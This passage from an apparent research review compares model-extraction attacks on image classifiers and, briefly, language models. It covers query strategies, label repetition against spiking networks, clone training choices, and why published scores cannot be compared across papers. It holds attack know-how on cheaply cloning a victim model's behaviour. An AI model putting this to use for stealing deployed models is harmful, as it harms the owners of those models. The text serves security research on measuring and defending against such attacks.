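| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs produced a better clone than 45,000 generated images. If the generated images were roughly balanced across classes, class entropy was about the same in all three columns, so it cannot explain the difference.

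As the number of queries grew, the gap between CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10 shrank from 11 points to 6, while the gap between generated images and CIFAR-10 grew from 16 to 18. A likely reason is that additional generated images were too similar to earlier ones, or that they all differed from real photographs in the same way.

Another result fits the first of these explanations. With 45,000 queries, the clone trained on generated images reached 95.1% accuracy on new generated images but only 77.1% on CIFAR-10. The clone trained on CINIC-10 reached 71.0% on new CINIC-10 photographs and 89.4% on CIFAR-10. The authors conclude that the generated images were too simple. Simple images probably vary less within each class, but nobody measured this. An attacker who tests a clone only on generated images will overestimate how well it works on real ones.

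### Boundaries and ways of making queries

Biton Dor and Mirsky ran the best test of how closeness to the decision boundary affects accuracy by reversing BAM's fitness function. With the same number of queries, clones trained on low-confidence images were 1 to 12 points more accurate than clones trained on high-confidence images, although the two sets may also have differed in class balance.

A more recent comparison covers four ways of altering existing images. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, attacked ordinary neural networks and spiking ones, whose units exchange short pulses instead of continuous values. Every attack started from ten training images per class and had 102,400 hard-label queries. The clone always had the same architecture, and each result is an average over three runs. The attacks differed in how they made new images:

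- **Papernot and colleagues' attack** takes one step based on the clone's gradient.
- **N I-FGSM** takes five smaller steps that make the clone less certain of the victim's label.
- **T-RND** takes eleven steps towards a randomly chosen class other than the victim's answer.
- **COLOR** makes each colour channel brighter or darker at random, without using the clone.

T-RND is the only one that deliberately aims for every class. The table shows agreement with the victim on test images.

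| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, spiking | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, spiking | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 96.1% | 90.3% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| N I-FGSM | 87.0% | 90.9% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 22.6% | 28.9% |
| T-RND | 98.4% | 91.3% | 80.7% | 79.2% | 24.9% | 38.2% |
| COLOR | 83.4% | 88.1% | 72.8% | 73.5% | 30.7% | 35.4% |

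T-RND came first in five of the six columns, which suggests that aiming for every class helps. But it can also change a pixel by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 8 for N I-FGSM and about 25 for the other two attacks. This lets its images move further from the starting images, which could explain its lead equally well. Running all four attacks with the same limit would separate the two explanations.

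On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, COLOR was the most successful, although it doesn't use the clone. The clones in this case agreed with the victim on less than a third of test images, so their gradients were probably of little use.

All the CIFAR-10 clones were weak. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber got 51.0% agreement from 1,000 different CIFAR-10 photographs, also with hard labels and a clone trained from scratch. The networks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but more than 100,000 altered copies of 100 photographs seem to produce a much weaker clone than 1,000 different photographs do.

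#### When repeating a query is useful

The spiking victims convert pixels into pulses at random, so the same image can get different labels. Moshruba and Parsa therefore tested an attacker who sends every image five times and keeps the most common label. The budget then covered at most 20,480 different images. On MNIST, with Papernot and colleagues' attack, agreement on test images was 90.2%, compared with 90.3% when the attacker sent every image once. The more reliable labels almost fully made up for having a fifth as many distinct images.

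Repetition also made the clone more useful for attacking the victim. The share of adversarial examples that made the victim predict a chosen wrong class rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as the 11.4% for the ordinary network.

Randomness in the victim's answers also limits how closely any clone can agree with it. Moshruba and Parsa estimated this limit by sending the same inputs 25 times and calculating how often the victim gave its most common answer. For the spiking MNIST network on noise images, the limit was 63.6%. The clone's agreement of 37.8% on those images was 59% of that limit, almost the same as the 60.0% agreement reached against the ordinary network. Without this correction, the spiking network would seem much harder to copy on such inputs than it is.

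### How the attacker trains the clone

The attacker can change the clone's accuracy a great deal without changing the queries. In the experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs gave 50.4% accuracy with the small network trained from scratch and 82.3% with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. With 45,000 photographs, the gap shrank from 32 points to 5. The two clones differ in both architecture and pre-training, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The loss function also matters, since L1 and KL divergence gave accuracies 12.7 points apart in DB-DFMS.

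The victim's training also affects how closely the clone matches it. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber compared two ResNet-34 victims, one trained from scratch and one pre-trained on ImageNet. They sent both the same 45,000 generated images and trained the small clone from scratch on the answers. The clone agreed with the victim trained from scratch on 68.3% of test images and with the pre-trained victim on 51.0%. When the clone was also pre-trained and the queries were CIFAR-10 photographs, the pre-trained victim was easier to copy.

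In one study, clones copied correct predictions far better than mistakes. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and identical architectures for victim and clone, the clone gave the right answer on 98.4% of the test images that the victim classified correctly. It repeated the victim's wrong answer on only 21.1% of the others. High agreement is therefore easier to reach when the victim is more accurate, because it makes fewer mistakes. The paper concludes that the victim's accuracy limits agreement, but this is a tendency and not a strict limit. One clone in the study agreed with its victim on 91.95% of test images, although the victim's accuracy was 91.76%.

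Researchers who trained 180 clones for each of three victims concluded that earlier work had overstated the importance of some factors and understated that of others. Knowing the victim's architecture matters less than choosing a clone that suits the attacker's data. A data-free attack can work without millions of queries; in their experiments, 10,000 generated images chosen by active learning produced a clone with 78.5% accuracy. The factors that earlier work understated include the victim's accuracy, the complexity of the attacker's data, and whether the victim and clone were trained in the same way.

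Active learning changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +4.9 points, and it helped against every victim once the budget reached 10,000 queries. But much of the reduction in queries probably comes from the attack's two public resources, Stable Diffusion and the ImageNet pre-training.

### Clones that agree equally well with the victim

Two clones can agree with the victim equally often and still behave differently. If each agrees with it on 96% of test images, they may disagree with each other on up to 8%.

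The researchers behind *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* studied how much clones can differ in this way. They extracted one clone for each victim and attack, then made thousands of slightly different versions of it by randomly switching off parts of the network. The share switched off ranged from 1% to 10%. They used two measures:

- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of inputs on which any single version disagrees with the original clone.
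- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one version disagrees with it.

On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, the versions agreed with the victim about 96% of the time. Discrepancy stayed below 4.4%, so no single version was very different from the original clone. But ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%, meaning that many patients would have received a different prediction from at least one version.

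Ambiguity depends heavily on the number of versions. If each version had one chance in 5,000 of changing the label of a given image, the chance that at least one of 5,000 versions changed it would be 63%. The high figures therefore don't mean that two separately trained clones would disagree on a third of patients. Discrepancy is a better guide to how often they would disagree. It reached 8% to 10% for predictions of income from survey data, even when the researchers switched off at most 3% of the network.

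On the income and employment tasks, versions with similar agreement also differed noticeably in the gap between Black and white people's rates of favourable predictions. An attacker who sells a clone's predictions could therefore treat one group worse than the victim does, and the difference would not show in overall agreement.

All the versions come from small changes to a single clone. More varied queries might limit such differences, but the researchers did not compare more and less varied query sets.

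The choice of test inputs can reverse the ranking of the attacks. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Moshruba and Parsa found that COLOR had the highest agreement on test images, at 30.7%, and the lowest on noise images, at 14.6%. The attack by Papernot and colleagues had 24.4% agreement on test images and 65.4% on noise.

Language models show a similar conflict between measures. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six extraction attacks with 1,000 queries each, and no attack came first in all three of task accuracy, similarity to the victim's answers and lack of repetition. The clone from Model Leeching repeated itself least, but its answers were also the least similar to the victim's. The repetition measure covers the clones' answers, so it doesn't show how diverse the attackers' queries were.

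### Why scores do not carry over between papers

Combining results from different papers is not a reliable way to get more than six points for the correlation between diversity and accuracy. DFME's CIFAR-10 scores already varied between the papers compared earlier, and tests against four other victim models widen the range. All results in the table use soft labels.

| Study | Victim (accuracy) | Queries | Clone's accuracy |
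|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | ResNet-34 (95.5%) | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Liu, Wen and colleagues | ResNet-34 (93.0%) | 20 million | 86.9% |
| Biton Dor and Mirsky | AlexNet (82.5%) | 10 million | 58% |
| Biton Dor and Mirsky | DenseNet (77.1%) | 10 million | 56% |
| Biton Dor and Mirsky | ResNet-9 (80.8%) | 10 million | 36% |
| Biton Dor and Mirsky | LeNet (83.0%) | 10 million | 35% |

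The AlexNet victim's lower accuracy explains only part of the 29-point gap between 86.9% and 58%, because DFME's clone reached 93% of the victim's accuracy in one study and 70% in the other. The smaller query budget probably explains little, since Truong and colleagues had already reached 85% after about 10 million queries. Other causes could include the victim's architecture, the version of ResNet-18 used as the clone, and the attack's settings. Biton Dor and Mirsky used DFME's published defaults, which Truong and colleagues had chosen for other victims.

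Such differences can reverse a ranking. In its own paper, DisGUIDE reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and beat DFME by 6 points. In the tests by Biton Dor and Mirsky, DisGUIDE reached only 36% against the AlexNet victim, 22 points below DFME. Comparing DisGUIDE's score from one paper with DFME's score from the other would put either DFME 52 points ahead or DisGUIDE 36 points ahead, depending on which paper supplied which score.

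Attacks can rank differently depending on whether the clone's accuracy is measured in absolute terms or relative to the victim's. Black-Box Ripper's clone reached 79.0% accuracy against a victim with 82.5%, and DFMS-HL's reached 84.5% against a victim with 95.6%. DFMS-HL's clone is more accurate, but Black-Box Ripper recovered 96% of its victim's accuracy and DFMS-HL recovered 88%. The two attacks also used different proxy data and different kinds of labels.

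Query counts are also unreliable. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber could only estimate that Black-Box Ripper used more than 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, whereas Biton Dor and Mirsky counted 604 million when they ran it. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of the field, had already criticized many papers for omitting the number of queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues have since proposed comparing attacks only after setting out what each attacker knows and can do.

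Comparisons within one study avoid many of these problems, because the attacks share a victim and usually a budget. But researchers may tune their own attack more carefully than competing ones, and a small lead may disappear when the victim changes. DB-DFMS beat DFME by 1.6 points in the study that presents diversity as the key factor, whereas DFME's accuracy varied by 23 points across the four victims that Biton Dor and Mirsky tested.
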